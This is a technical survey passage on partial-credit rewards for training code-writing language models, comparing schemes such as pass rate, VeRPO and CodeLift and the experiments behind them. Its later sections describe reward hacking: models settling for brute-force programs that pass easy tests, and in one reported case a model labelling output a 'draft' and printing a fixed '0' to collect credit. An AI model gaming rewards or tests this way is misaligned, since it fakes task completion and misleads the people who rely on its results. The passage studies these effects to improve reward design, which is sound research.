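Passing the hard test adds 0.67 × (1 − 0.2), or about 0.54, to the program's score. But the program passes only 90 easy tests, while the average program passes 95, and this difference subtracts 0.15 × 5, or 0.75, which is more than the hard test added.

This form of the equation also shows a limit to the argument, because a test that every program passes has p_ij = ρ_j = 1 and drops out of the advantage, however much it adds to the mean. Easy tests therefore matter only to the extent that some programs fail them. Suppose 100 tests have a pass rate of 95% and 10 have a pass rate of 20%, all with equal weight. The easy tests supply 98% of the mean score (95 of 97 expected passes). But the typical size of a test's contribution to an advantage is proportional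 to ρ(1 − ρ), and by that measure the easy tests' share is lower, about 75%.

This may not always be a bias, either. A full pass requires the easy tests too, so a program that fails five more of them than average may really be worse. The correction makes most sense when the easy failures share a single cause that is simple to fix, or when many of the easy tests check the same thing.

Weighting by difficulty alone has a limited effect. The weights exp(−2ρ) run from 1 for a test nobody passes to 0.135 for a test everybody passes, a ratio of 7.4. Wang and colleagues prove a bound which implies that if the easy tests outnumber the hard ones by more than this ratio, the easy tests contribute more to the mean than the hard ones do, wherever one draws the line between easy and hard.

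Easy tests often do outnumber hard ones by that much. Wang and colleagues measured the pass rate of each test with Qwen3-8B before any training, and counted a test as easy if more than 80% of programs passed it. Over 90% of the tests were easy in 53% of the problems in TACO, 58% of those in CodeContests and 57% of those in PrimeIntellect, another collection. Tests of medium difficulty also became easy during training.

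These percentages cover all problems, including those the model already solves. If a model solves a problem nine times in ten, every test of that problem is easy by this definition. The skew could be smaller on problems the model never solves, where partial credit matters most.

### Correcting for the number of easy tests

Wang and colleagues' method, VeRPO, divides each test's weight by the number of tests with a similar pass rate. To count them it uses a smooth estimate:

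N_j = sum over all tests l of exp(−(ρ_j − ρ_l)² / 2σ²)

A test with the same pass rate as test j adds 1 to the count, and a test with a very different pass rate adds almost nothing. The width σ, which decides what counts as similar, is half the standard deviation of the problem's pass rates. The weight is then

w_j = exp(−2ρ_j) / N_j

(with a tiny constant added to N_j for numerical safety). A hundred tests with the same pass rate now have about as much total weight as a single test would. In the example with 100 easy tests and one hard one, the weight of each easy test falls from 0.15 to 0.0015. Passing five fewer easy tests now lowers the score by less than 0.01, and the program that passed the hard test gets an advantage of +0.53 instead of −0.21.

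For the group A, A, B, B, the weights come out as follows.

| Tests | Share of programs passing | Weight of each test | Weight of all together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.132 | 0.13 |
| 2 to 12 | 0.5 | 0.033 | 0.37 |
| 13 to 20 | 0 | 0.125 | 1.00 |

A gets 0.13 + 0.37 = 0.50 and B gets 0.13. A program that passes every test would get 1.50, since the weights need not add up to 1. The correction moves two thirds of the available reward to the long tests, but B's advantage is still negative, at −0.18.

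VeRPO recomputes the weights for every group, whereas MiMo measures difficulty once, before training. Fixed weights become outdated as the model improves. Recomputing them avoids this, but makes a program's score depend on the other programs in its group.

VeRPO also keeps a separate reward for a full pass. When the model may try several times in one rollout, each program gets its own partial score, and the rollout gets 0.95^n if its last program passes every test after n tries. VeRPO computes one advantage from the partial scores and another from the full-pass reward, then adds them. If no rollout in the group solves the problem, the full-pass advantage is zero for all of them and only the partial scores contribute.

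### Merging tests that always agree

Two tests can have the same pass rate without checking the same thing. In a group of four programs, two might pass one test while the other two pass another. VeRPO treats these tests as near-duplicates because half the programs pass each. Xu and colleagues instead merge two tests only if exactly the same programs pass them, and they merge programs that pass exactly the same tests. They then weight each merged test by the share of distinct programs that fail it, scaled so that all the weights add up to 1.

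The group A, A, B, B contains two distinct programs. Both pass test 1, so its weight is 0. One of the two, B, fails tests 2 to 12, and both fail tests 13 to 20, so these sets have raw weights of 0.5 and 1, which scale to 1/3 and 2/3. A scores 0.33, B scores 0, and a program that passes every test would score 1. Two thirds of the weight goes to tests that neither program passes, and those tests can't separate the programs until one of them succeeds.

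Xu and colleagues designed this method for a different kind of task, in which the model edits an existing software project to fix a reported problem. Most of the tests there check that the edit has not broken anything, so they already pass before the model does anything. In one of their examples, the unedited code passes 65 of 66 tests, a pass rate of 0.985. An edit can therefore raise the pass rate by at most 0.015 but lower it by as much as 0.985. They scored the same edits with the plain pass rate and with their weights. Under the plain pass rate, the average loss for an edit that broke more than it fixed was 3.71 times the average gain for one that made progress. Under their weights, the ratio was 1.08.

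One simple fix for such tasks, which they used for comparison, is the harmonic mean of two pass rates:

R = 2fp / (f + p)

where f is the pass rate on tests that should start passing and p is the pass rate on tests that should keep passing. An unedited project has f = 0 and gets 0, however many old tests it passes.

Merging can also change which of two attempts ranks higher. In a task from pandas, a Python library for data analysis, three tests checked for the same kind of warning, while two other required behaviours had one test each. Four more tests passed on every attempt. One edit passed the three warning tests but failed the tests for the other two behaviours, so it passed 7 of the 9 tests. Another passed those two but failed the warning tests, so it passed 6. The first edit therefore had the higher pass rate, 0.78 to 0.67. After merging, the three warning tests counted once and the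 second edit scored higher, 0.625 to 0.375.

### The schemes side by side

The table applies each scheme to the three programs. The last two columns give program A's advantage in two different groups, calculated as its score minus the group's mean, without dividing by the standard deviation. For VeRPO, the three scores use the weights from the group A, A, B, B, and the advantages cover only the partial scores. The difficulty groups use the illustrative values 0.4 and 0.6.

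| Scheme | A | B | C | A's advantage in A, A, B, B | A's advantage in A, A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Pass rate | 0.60 | 0.05 | 1 | +0.275 | +0.04 |
| Four levels (*CodeRL*) | −0.30 | −0.30 | 1 | 0 | −0.33 |
| Ladder (*SecureCodeRL*) | 0.84 | 0.62 | 1 | +0.11 | +0.02 |
| Fraction before first failure | 0.60 | 0.05 | 1 | +0.275 | +0.04 |
| The same, squared (*RefineRL*) | 0.36 | 0.0025 | 1 | +0.18 | −0.07 |
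| Difficulty groups, strict (*MiMo*) | 0.40 | 0 | 1 | +0.20 | −0.05 |
| Difficulty groups, soft (*MiMo*) | 0.40 | 0.03 | 1 | +0.18 | −0.06 |
| Weights by input size (*X-Coder*) | 0.42 | 0.02 | 1 | +0.20 | −0.05 |
| Density-corrected weights (VeRPO) | 0.50 | 0.13 | 1.50 | +0.18 | −0.10 |
| Merged tests (*CodeLift*) | 0.33 | 0 | 1 | +0.17 | −0.08 |

No scheme ranks B above A, and no choice of weights could. A passes every test that B passes and 11 more, so any reward that never goes down when a program passes an extra test must score A at least as high as B. Weights can change the ranking only when each program passes a test the other fails, as with the two pandas edits. A reward that took into account that B is one word away from correct would need information that the test results don't contain.

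The more elaborate schemes differ from the pass rate once a full pass appears in the group. With A, A, B, C, the pass rate and the ladder still push the model slightly towards brute force, because A scores above the mean. Squaring, difficulty groups and the other weights put A below the mean, so only C gains. The binary reward has the same effect, so such a group already provides a training signal without partial credit. Partial credit is meant for problems that nobody in the group has solved, and there every scheme that scores A and B differently reinforces A. If the trainer divides by the standard deviation, all of these schemes give the same advantages in the group A, A, B, B, with +1 for brute force and −1 for the right algorithm.

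## Does partial credit produce better programmers? The experiments

Partial credit lets a model learn from problems it never solves, but the model may learn a bad approach, such as brute force. Experiments have given conflicting results on which effect matters more. In the most direct comparison, replacing the binary reward with the pass rate brought no lasting benefit. In other experiments, weighting the tests, or using partial credit only at the start of training, produced large gains.

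### Pass rate against binary reward

Li and colleagues trained pairs of models that differed only in the reward. The training set had 3,521 problems from LiveCodeBench and from LeetCodeDataset, a collection of problems from a website for practising programming. The test set had 403 newer problems from the same two sources. Each run took 768 steps, with 64 problems per step and 16 rollouts per problem.

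They trained three open models with GRPO, and one of them also with RLOO. RLOO compares each rollout's reward with the average reward of the others in its group and does not divide by the standard deviation. The table gives the results on the test problems as percentages.

| Model and method | Pass@1, binary | Pass@1, pass rate | Pass@16, binary | Pass@16, pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6 | 40.9 | 57.6 | 55.6 |
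| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0 | 40.8 | 58.8 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4 | 44.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9 | 22.8 | 30.5 | 28.8 |

The two rewards gave almost the same pass@1 in three of the four pairs, and the binary reward was 2.2 points ahead in the other. Pass@16 was about two points lower with the pass-rate reward in all four pairs, so the models trained on partial credit solved slightly fewer problems when they had 16 tries. Partial credit is meant to help models solve new problems, so one would hope for the opposite result.

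In the main run (DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with GRPO), the pass-rate reward gave faster progress at first, but the binary reward caught up, so a shorter run would have favoured partial credit. The early lead was smaller with RLOO. Li and colleagues suggest that GRPO's division by the standard deviation magnifies small differences between partial scores. Suppose half the programs in a group pass 50% of the tests and the other half pass 55%. GRPO gives them advantages of −1 and +1, the same as if half had solved the problem. With RLOO, which skips this division, the advantages are only about −0.03 and +0.03.

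They also checked whether partial credit helped the model solve different training problems, counting a problem as solved if at least one sampled program passed every test. The versions of the main model trained with partial credit and with the binary reward agreed on 97% of the problems, with both solving 2,650 and neither solving 774. Of the remaining 97 problems, one version solved 52 and the other solved 45. So nearly all the problems that the binary reward left unsolved were also unsolved with partial credit.

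The two versions got the same result on 94% of the test problems. The model trained with the binary reward solved 15 problems that the other missed, and the other solved 8 that it missed. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about one time in five.

Two refinements of the pass rate did no better with the same model. Giving harder tests more weight led to a pass@1 of 40.4% and a pass@16 of 55.3%. Using the pass rate for the first 256 steps and the binary reward for the other 512 led to 40.6% and 57.8%, almost exactly the result of using the binary reward throughout. (The weighting was an approximation of the one in *MiMo*, whose details are not public, and Li and colleagues did not tune the training settings separately for each reward.)

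### Does partial credit push towards correct programs?

To see why the extra signal did not help, Li and colleagues measured what a single update does. They took an early version of the model from the pass-rate run and 392 problems on which none of its 16 rollouts was a full pass. For each problem, a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, had written a solution that passed every test. They then applied one small GRPO update for that problem and measured how it changed the probability of the known solution:

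Δ = log π'(y* | x) − log π(y* | x)

Here y* is the known solution, and π and π' are the model's probabilities before and after the update. If Δ is positive, the update made the correct solution more likely.

With the pass-rate reward, Δ was close to zero for most problems. For comparison, the researchers added a rewritten copy of the known solution to each group and gave it a reward of 1, which made Δ noticeably higher with either reward. The comparison is a little unfair, since training on a near-copy of a solution is bound to make that solution more likely. But the near-zero result is informative on its own, because it comes from the problems that partial credit is supposed to help with.

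The measurement has limits. A problem can have many correct solutions, and an update could make one that wasn't measured more likely. Small effects could also add up over hundreds of steps, as Li and colleagues acknowledge.

They next picked 20 problems at random and applied the update from one rollout at a time. In many groups, some rollouts made the known solution more likely and others made it less likely, so their effects largely cancelled.

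To find out what kinds of programs caused this, they had DeepSeek-R1 compare each failed program with the known solution and classify the error. They called a program helpful if it was close to the known solution and a small fix would probably make it work. They called it harmful if it used a different core algorithm, relied on a rule of thumb that happened to fit the tests, or was too slow. Program B from the earlier example, which has one wrong word, would be helpful. The brute-force program A and the matrix program that passed 84% of its tests would be harmful.

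Of the 392 problems, 318 had both helpful and harmful programs in the same group. In 116 of these (36.5%), the best harmful program passed more tests than the best helpful one. In 225 of the 392 (57.4%), at least one harmful program had a positive advantage while at least one helpful program had a negative one, so the update favoured the harmful program over the helpful one.

These figures show that the pass rate is a poor guide, though it doesn't consistently favor harmful programs over helpful ones. In the other 63.5% of mixed groups, the best helpful program scored at least as high as the best harmful one. The criterion behind the 57.4% figure is also easy to meet, since one such pair among 16 programs is enough.

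The results also depend on the judge. Li and colleagues repeated the classification with other instructions and with a second model, GPT-5.4. The 36.5% figure stayed between 28.8% and 37.4%, but the 57.4% figure fell to 21.7% when they told DeepSeek-R1 to call a program harmful only on strong evidence.

### Weighted tests plus a reward for full passes

Wang and colleagues got much better results from partial credit with VeRPO, which combines its corrected test weights with a separate reward for passing every test. They trained Qwen3-8B, letting it write up to four programs per rollout.

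The table gives pass@1 on two benchmarks, with and without the separate full-pass reward. For comparison, ordinary GRPO with a binary reward scored 31.61% on the problems from the contest site Codeforces and 30.50% on LiveCodeBench.

| Partial credit | Codeforces, partial credit alone | Codeforces, with full-pass reward | LiveCodeBench, partial credit alone | LiveCodeBench, with full-pass reward |
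|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 34.68 | – | 30.64 |
| Pass rate | 29.41 | 35.75 | 29.64 | 32.00 |
| Weights for difficulty only | 35.23 | 35.11 | 30.28 | 30.57 |
| VeRPO's weights | 37.62 | 40.44 | 31.14 | 33.07 |

Used alone, the plain pass rate did worse than the binary reward on both benchmarks, which agrees with Li and colleagues. The full method beat the binary reward by 8.83 points on Codeforces.

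About a third of that gain, however, comes from VeRPO's full-pass reward, which also favours solving the problem in fewer tries. With that reward and no partial credit, the model scored 34.68%. Adding the plain pass rate raised that by only 1.07 points, while adding VeRPO's weighted score raised it by 5.76, so the choice of weights mattered much more than simply having partial credit.

The gains were also smaller elsewhere. On LiveCodeBench, VeRPO beat the binary reward by 2.57 points. Averaged over six benchmarks, it led by 3.12 points when the model could write several programs and by 1.26 points when the model had one attempt in both training and testing. With the smaller Qwen3-4B, VeRPO improved the average from 52.33% to 55.86%.

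### Counting tests up to the first failure

*RefineRL* also found a clear benefit. It compared three rewards for training Qwen3-4B-2507 on the same data: binary, the fraction of tests passed before the first failure, and the square of that fraction. The table gives pass@1 on two sets of LiveCodeBench problems.

| Reward | LiveCodeBench v5 | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 62.65 | 55.21 |
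| Binary | 64.22 | 55.36 |
| Fraction before the first failure | 68.23 | 59.86 |
| The same, squared | 70.40 | 61.57 |

The binary reward hardly improved the model. The simple fraction added at least four points on each set, and squaring it added about two more. The three rewards ranked in the same order when the model could revise its program up to 16 times at test time.

Li and colleagues had trained an older version of the same 4-billion-parameter model and found the binary reward slightly better. The training data may explain part of the difference. Only 4,500 of *RefineRL*'s 8,692 training prompts were plain problems. The rest also contained a program the model had written earlier, which it had to repair or check again, and 3,822 of those programs were wrong. Choosing problems the model has already failed probably produces more groups with no full pass, where partial credit can help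 more. The groups were also small, with eight rollouts each.

The kind of failure may also matter. Most of the failed programs in these prompts gave a wrong answer and only about a tenth ran out of time, so slow brute force was a less common way to fail, at least at the start of training.

### Partial credit as a warm-up

Partial credit has had its most striking success on problems the model could not solve at all. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) invented a small programming language based on Manufactoria, a puzzle game about factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. A program can remove a colour from the front of the tape and choose its next step based on that colour, or add a colour to the end. Because the language was new, the model could not have seen solutions in it before.

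Their main experiment used a family of problems called HAS. Each problem requires a program that accepts a tape if it contains a certain sequence, such as blue, red, red, red. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 had a pass@128 of zero on this family. In one typical attempt, its program rejected the tape at the first colour that did not fit instead of continuing to search. The program also lacked the keywords that specify what each step does.

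They trained on 742 HAS problems, with 48 problems per step and 16 rollouts per problem, and compared three rewards:

- With the binary reward, the model made no progress.
- With the pass-rate reward, it improved for about 100 steps and then stalled. Fewer than 0.01% of its programs were full passes.
- With about 100 steps of the pass-rate reward followed by the binary reward, the share of full passes stayed below 1% for some 450 more steps. Then it rose suddenly, and the model ended up solving nearly every problem.

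Sun and colleagues call the sudden rise grokking, a term for abrupt improvement after a long period with little visible change. They saw the same pattern with a larger model, Nemotron-14B.

The long flat period makes sense given how rare the first successes were. Each step produced 768 programs, so if 0.01% of them pass every test, there is one full pass about every 13 steps. At 0.1%, there are about three every four steps. Training with the binary reward can build on these few successes, but a developer who watched only the average score for the first few hundred steps might well have concluded that the method had failed.

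### Why switch to the binary reward?

If partial credit gets the model to its first full passes, it may seem odd to take it away. The reason is that partial successes compete with full ones. Take a group of 16 in which one program passes every test, eight pass 90% and seven pass 30%. GRPO gives them these advantages:

| Reward | The full pass | Each program at 90% | Each program at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
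| Pass rate | +1.17 | +0.84 | −1.13 |
| Binary | +3.87 | −0.26 | −0.26 |

With the pass-rate reward, the eight programs that pass 90% of the tests have a combined advantage of 6.74, nearly six times that of the one program that passes them all. If the eight share a flawed approach, the update mostly strengthens that approach. With the binary reward, the update makes only the fully passing program more likely.

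The same problem appears in experiments outside programming. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), a model had to produce an exact piece of text, and one version of the reward gave partial credit for coming close. A strong starting model produced fewer exact matches with this reward than with one that gave credit only for an exact match. In a separate experiment on AIME mathematics problems, a second model gave partial credit for the reasoning. A weak starting model's average reward rose to about 0.6, but its exact-match rate stayed at 0%. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) describes a similar effect when a model has to follow two instructions at once. Giving half the reward for following one of them can hold back training, compared with rewarding the model only when it follows both.

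If the developer switches to the binary reward before the model has produced any full passes, the reward gives the model no signal to learn from. Switching late gives the model longer to settle into programs that are only partly right. Sun and colleagues switched around when the pass rate stopped improving. Counting the full passes in each step would be a more direct check that the binary reward can provide a signal.

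A cap on partial credit can have much the same effect without a switch. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping*, gave a reward of 1.1 for passing every test, −0.1 for passing none, and a tenth of the pass rate for anything in between. In the group above, the full pass would get an advantage of +3.85 and all the others would get negative advantages, almost as with the binary reward. In a group with no full pass, the partial rewards still favor attempts that pass more tests, and dividing by the standard deviation makes up for their small size.

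The measured benefit was tiny. On Qwen3-32B, the capped reward raised the LiveCodeBench score from 67.84% to 68.39% and the Codeforces score from 38.47% to 38.50%. But Zhang and colleagues trained only on problems that the model already solved in 20% to 90% of attempts, so few groups of attempts would have had no program that passed every test. They wanted instead to soften the effect of faulty tests written by a language model, because a binary reward gives nothing to a correct program that fails one faulty test.

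### Where the warm-up helps and where it fails

Sun and colleagues found that a warm-up can also help when the model already succeeds occasionally. On the REGEX family, where the program must recognise a repeating pattern, a 100-step warm-up with the pass-rate reward made later training faster and steadier. Training with the binary reward from the start was slow, and performance sometimes fell.

Two changes shortened the flat period on HAS. The first saved successful attempts and added up to three of them to the group when the same problem came up again. The sudden rise came earlier, but the model then took longer to reach its final level. The second showed the model which tests its program had failed and let it continue writing. This also brought the rise forward, but it made training less stable, and the model sometimes simply repeated its wrong answer.

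The warm-up failed on a harder family called PREPEND. The pass rate rose a little and levelled off, and the model never wrote a program that passed every test. Sun and colleagues conclude that whether the method works depends on the model's ability and the difficulty of the problems.

The PREPEND problems suggest a more specific reason. The program has to put a sequence such as blue, red at the front of the tape, but the language can only add colours at the end. One solution is to add a marker colour at the end, add blue and red after it, and move the original colours one at a time from the front to the back until the marker comes up. A program that just adds blue and red at the end gives the right result for an empty tape, or for a tape that already holds only blue, red. It can earn some credit this way but is no closer to the full procedure. On HAS, by contrast, the model could correct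 its mistakes one at a time, and each correction could make the program pass more tests.

In *Scheduled Partial-Credit RL for Reliable Code Generation with Small Language Models (WIP)*, Sijwali and Saha (2026) reversed the order of the rewards, training a 1.3-billion-parameter model with a binary reward first and partial credit afterwards. The model wrote valid code for 63% of 100 problems, compared with 27% when training used partial credit from the start. But it passed at least one test on only 9% of the problems. The experiment is about getting a very small model to write code that runs, so it is weak evidence about the best order for a model that can already do that.

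### Later tests

Xu and colleagues compared several rewards for training Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct to repair existing software projects. They tested the model on 500 problems from SWE-bench Verified and 266 from SWE-bench Pro, which requires more complex changes across several files. The table gives pass@1.

| Reward | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.00 | 12.17 |
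| Binary | 34.63 | 16.54 |
| Harmonic mean of new and old tests | 34.45 | 16.92 |
| VeRPO's weights | 34.45 | 19.50 |
| Harmonic mean, with credit for intermediate versions | 35.55 | 19.36 |
| *CodeLift* | 38.30 | 20.16 |

Training with the plain pass rate quickly collapsed, so the table omits it. Fixed weights based on difficulty also led to a clear decline. In these tasks, an edit can lower the pass rate far more than it can raise it.

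VeRPO's weights avoided the collapse. They did no better than the binary reward on SWE-bench Verified but scored almost three points higher on SWE-bench Pro, a difference of about eight problems.

*CodeLift*, Xu and colleagues' own method, did best on both. It merges tests that always pass or fail together, and it also scores the project at intermediate points, when the model runs its own tests, so an early edit that makes progress gets credit even if a later one undoes it. The intermediate scoring seems to account for some of the improvement, since adding it to the harmonic mean raised the scores by 1.1 and 2.4 points. The size of *CodeLift*'s lead also depends on when it is measured, because late in training the binary model's score on SWE-bench Verified moved between 30.4% and 35.0%, while *CodeLift*'s stayed near 36%.

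*Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (2026) found no benefit in a smaller test, in which Qwen3-8B had to solve generated tasks that require combining several operations. Failed attempts earned 0.3 times the fraction of outputs they got right. Scores stayed close to those from the binary reward at every checkpoint. The average partial reward among failed attempts fell from 0.113 to 0.055 during training, so the model was not simply learning to collect partial credit.

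### Why the results differ

The mix of training problems probably explains much of the conflict between the results of Li and colleagues and those of Sun and colleagues. Both groups trained first on the pass rate and then on the binary reward. Li and colleagues used 3,521 varied problems, and after the switch each problem came up about nine times, for about 150 rollouts per problem. If training on the pass rate had raised the chance of solving a problem from zero to one in a thousand, the chance of even one success in those 150 rollouts would have been only 14%.

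In the HAS experiment, all 742 problems needed much the same strategy, so a success on one could help with the rest. The model wrote about 345,000 programs during the flat period, which at one success in a thousand would give about 350 examples of the same skill. Sun and colleagues similarly argue that in a large mixture, the model seldom gets enough practice on any one hard problem. They recommend tracking the hard problems separately, since an average over the whole mixture would hide progress on them.

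None of these experiments tested this explanation directly, for example by running a long warm-up followed by the switch on only the contest problems that a model never solves. Contest problems also differ from HAS in other ways. They often have a brute-force solution that passes many tests, and improving that solution does not lead to the right algorithm, even with more practice.

So it matters whether a program that passes more tests is closer to a solution. This was usually true on HAS, but it need not be on PREPEND and many contest problems. Partial credit is most dangerous when the model can earn it without attempting the problem. This happened in *Agnostics* (2025), where a small reward for any program that ran without crashing lowered the final scores. Before using partial credit, a developer could read some of the highest-scoring failures and check whether a small change would make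 them correct.

Some of the other differences come from calibration, the choice of how much each test counts. Li and colleagues set the weights once, before training, and saw no benefit. Fixed weights also failed for Xu and colleagues. VeRPO and *CodeLift* change the weights as the model improves, and both did better. But good weights are not always needed, since the plain pass rate worked as a warm-up on HAS. And on SWE-bench Verified, VeRPO's weights were no better than the binary reward.

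Partial credit has another use when the model can revise its work. Suppose a rollout contains four programs and only the last passes every test. Ordinary GRPO gives all four the same advantage, including the three that failed. Wang and colleagues score each program separately, so the model can learn which revisions improved the program and which made it worse. This fits with VeRPO's larger gains when the model could make several attempts. But the plain pass rate did worse than the binary reward in that setting too, so allowing several attempts is not enough to make partial credit help.

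Model size is a less likely explanation. Models with about 4 billion parameters did slightly worse with partial credit in Li and colleagues' experiment, but better in the experiments by Sun and colleagues and Wang and colleagues, and in *RefineRL*.

Some of the smaller differences may just be chance. Most of these comparisons give one result per reward and don't show how much it would vary if the developers repeated the training. Sancaktar and colleagues found that runs on hard problems can differ a good deal because of the random seed alone. A difference of half a point, like the one Zhang and colleagues found on LiveCodeBench, could easily disappear in a second run, but the rise from zero to nearly 100% on HAS is too large to be chance.

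## How partial credit pays for easy tests and neglects hard ones

Partial credit can train a model to settle for partial solutions to problems it rarely solves. On such a problem, a program that reliably passes the easy tests can earn more on average than repeated attempts at a full solution, even though a full pass earns the highest reward. A model that could solve the problem every time would gain nothing by settling for a partial solution. Settling for one is a form of reward hacking, which means earning reward without accomplishing the intended task.

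### A safe program against a risky one

Take the problem of finding the largest sum of consecutive entries again, with its 12 short tests and 8 long ones. Suppose the model has two ways to approach it:

- Brute force always passes the 12 short tests and never passes the long ones.
- The right algorithm is harder to write. One attempt in ten is a full pass, and the other nine have a bug and pass only one test.

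Under the binary reward, brute force earns 0 and the right algorithm earns 0.1 on average. Under the pass rate, brute force earns 0.6 every time, while the right algorithm averages

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.145

The pass rate favours brute force by a factor of four, whereas the binary reward favours the right algorithm. Squaring the scores lowers brute force to 0.36 and the right algorithm to 0.102, so brute force still scores much higher.

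How reliable would the right algorithm have to be to catch up? Let p be its chance of a full pass, a the reward for brute force and b the reward for a buggy attempt. If a full pass earns 1, the two approaches earn the same when

p + (1 − p)b = a

p = (a − b) / (1 − b)

For the pass rate, this gives 0.55/0.95, or 58%. If the model gets the right algorithm to work less often than that, it gets a higher average reward by not attempting it.

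Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *COBALT*, a method for training models to revise their programs over several turns, ran into this problem in preliminary experiments. When the reward was the pass rate, their models learned to keep writing partially correct programs. They switched to four levels: 1 for a full pass, 0.2 for passing at least half the tests, 0 for passing fewer, and −0.1 for passing none. The table compares this scheme with some of the earlier ones. (The difficulty groups are again worth 0.4 and 0.6.)

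| Reward | Brute force | Right algorithm, working one time in ten | Success rate at which the right algorithm catches up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 0 | 0.10 | Anything above 0 |
| Pass rate | 0.60 | 0.145 | 58% |
| Sijwali and Saha's ladder | 0.84 | 0.66 | 58% |
| Strict difficulty groups, as in *MiMo* | 0.40 | 0.10 | 40% |
| Squared reward, as in *RefineRL* | 0.36 | 0.10 | 36% |
| Chen and colleagues' four levels | 0.20 | 0.10 | 20% |

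Every scheme except the binary reward favours brute force here, although the later ones need a less reliable algorithm before the preference flips.

The calculation assumes that practice at one approach does not help with the other. This is true of brute force here and of the matrix program that Li and colleagues found, but not of the HAS problems, where the model could correct its mistakes one at a time.

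The preference also reinforces itself. Suppose the model first tries the right algorithm half the time, and 5% of its programs are full passes. About 56% of groups of 16 then contain at least one full pass. If training on the pass rate cuts attempts at the right algorithm to one in twenty, only 0.5% of programs are full passes, and only 8% of groups contain one. The average reward meanwhile rises from 0.37 to 0.58, so the training curve looks healthy even as the model practises the approach that could solve the problem less and less.

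### How small does the weight have to be?

A common compromise is to keep the binary reward and add a little partial credit with a weight of β:

R = (1 for a full pass, otherwise 0) + β × pass rate

Brute force now earns 0.6β, and the right algorithm averages 0.1 + 0.145β. They are equal when

0.6β = 0.1 + 0.145β

β = 0.1 / 0.455 ≈ 0.22

Below this weight, the right algorithm receives a higher reward. Apart from its penalty for passing no tests, Zhang and colleagues' capped reward amounts to a weight of 0.1, so the right algorithm would score higher under it in this example.

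The break-even weight depends heavily on how often the right algorithm works:

| Success rate of the right algorithm | Break-even β |
|---|---|
| 30% | 1.13 |
| 10% | 0.22 |
| 1% | 0.019 |
| 0.1% | 0.0018 |
| 0 | 0 |

On hard problems, which the model almost never solves, giving partial credit almost any weight favours brute-force solutions. A small weight prevents this on problems the model sometimes solves, but partial credit is least needed there.

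Even this protection can disappear if the trainer divides advantages by the standard deviation. The break-even calculation compares average rewards, and GRPO's updates follow average rewards only without that division. In a group with eight brute-force programs and eight attempts at the right algorithm, there is a 43% chance (0.9^8) that none of the attempts passes every test. When that happens, dividing by the standard deviation gives every brute-force program an advantage of +1 and every other program −1, whether β is 0.5 or 0.001.

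In the remaining groups, at least one attempt is a full pass and the right algorithm comes out ahead, but by less. Averaged over all the possible outcomes, the eight attempts at the right algorithm have these combined advantages:

| Reward | Without division | With division |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | +0.40 | +1.4 |
| Binary + 0.1 × pass rate | +0.22 | −2.5 |

So a weight of 0.1, though safely below the break-even value, still pushes the model towards brute force when the trainer divides by the standard deviation. Making β smaller barely helps, since the combined advantage only rises to about −2.1 as β approaches zero. When β is small enough, the tiny constant in the denominator outweighs it, but then partial credit has no effect either. A developer who relies on a small weight should leave out the division. Larger groups also help, because more of them contain at least one full pass.

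### Credit for printing anything at all

The safe option can be a program that makes no real attempt at the problem. *Agnostics* trained models to write in programming languages with little training data, such as Lua and Fortran. One experiment trained Qwen3-4B to solve Codeforces problems in Lua, with a reward of 1 for a full pass and 0.2 for a program that ended without an error but printed a wrong answer.

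The model learned to get the 0.2 without solving the problem. It often said it was giving a "draft" answer, then wrote a program that printed a fixed string such as "0" regardless of the problem. The table gives pass@1 on a Lua version of LiveCodeBench and on 105 Codeforces problems held out of training.

| Reward | LiveCodeBench in Lua | Held-out Codeforces problems |
|---|---|---|
| Full passes only | 23.00 | 24.76 |
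| With 0.2 for a wrong answer, first run | 18.57 | 13.33 |
| With 0.2 for a wrong answer, second run | 20.16 | 15.62 |

The LiveCodeBench difference could be partly chance. Two other runs that rewarded only full passes scored 19.87 and 21.58 there, so the ranges overlap. The drop of 9 to 11 points on the Codeforces problems is much harder to attribute to chance, though there is only one full-pass run to compare with. The loss may be larger on Codeforces because those problems are most like the ones where the model learned the trick.

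A reward of 0.2 seems small next to 1, but what matters is how it compares with a real attempt. Suppose a real attempt is a full pass with probability p, crashes or runs out of time with probability c, and otherwise prints a wrong answer. Its average reward is

p + 0.2 × (1 − p − c) = 0.2 + 0.8p − 0.2c

This average is below the 0.2 earned by printing "0" whenever the crash rate c is more than four times the solve rate p. For example, a model that solves 10% of its problems and crashes on 50% averages 0.18. Programs crash often when a model is weak in the language, so printing "0" could earn more than attempting a solution.

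Training could start without the extra reward. Before training, only 0.09% of the same model's attempts at the training problems were correct Fortran programs. Training with credit only for full passes, and with some advice about Fortran in the prompt, raised its score on a Fortran version of LiveCodeBench from about 0% to 15%.

Sijwali and Saha's ladder pays even more for an empty effort. Any program that prints something gets at least 0.6, while one that crashes gets 0.2. By the same calculation, a real attempt averages about

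0.6 + 0.4p − 0.4c

so printing "0" earns more unless real attempts succeed more often than they crash. The part of their reward that checks for insecure code doesn't help, because a program that prints a fixed string is perfectly secure.

In the pilot, the best trained version wrote valid Python for 60% of 20 problems, up from 45%, but passed at least one test on only one of them. The model may have been learning to write code that runs, as intended, or to produce filler. Two other trained versions fell to 15% and 25% valid code, so with only 20 problems it is hard to tell what the model learned from the reward. One way to keep the useful part of such a tiered reward is to stop rewarding output once the model reliably prints something.

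### Tests with answers that are easy to guess

Even when only correct answers are rewarded, a program that ignores its input can earn credit. If a problem asks for YES or NO and the answer to 12 of its 20 tests is NO, a program that always prints NO has a pass rate of 0.6, the same as brute force on the other problem. Similarly, a program that always prints −1 can earn credit on problems that ask for −1 when no solution exists.

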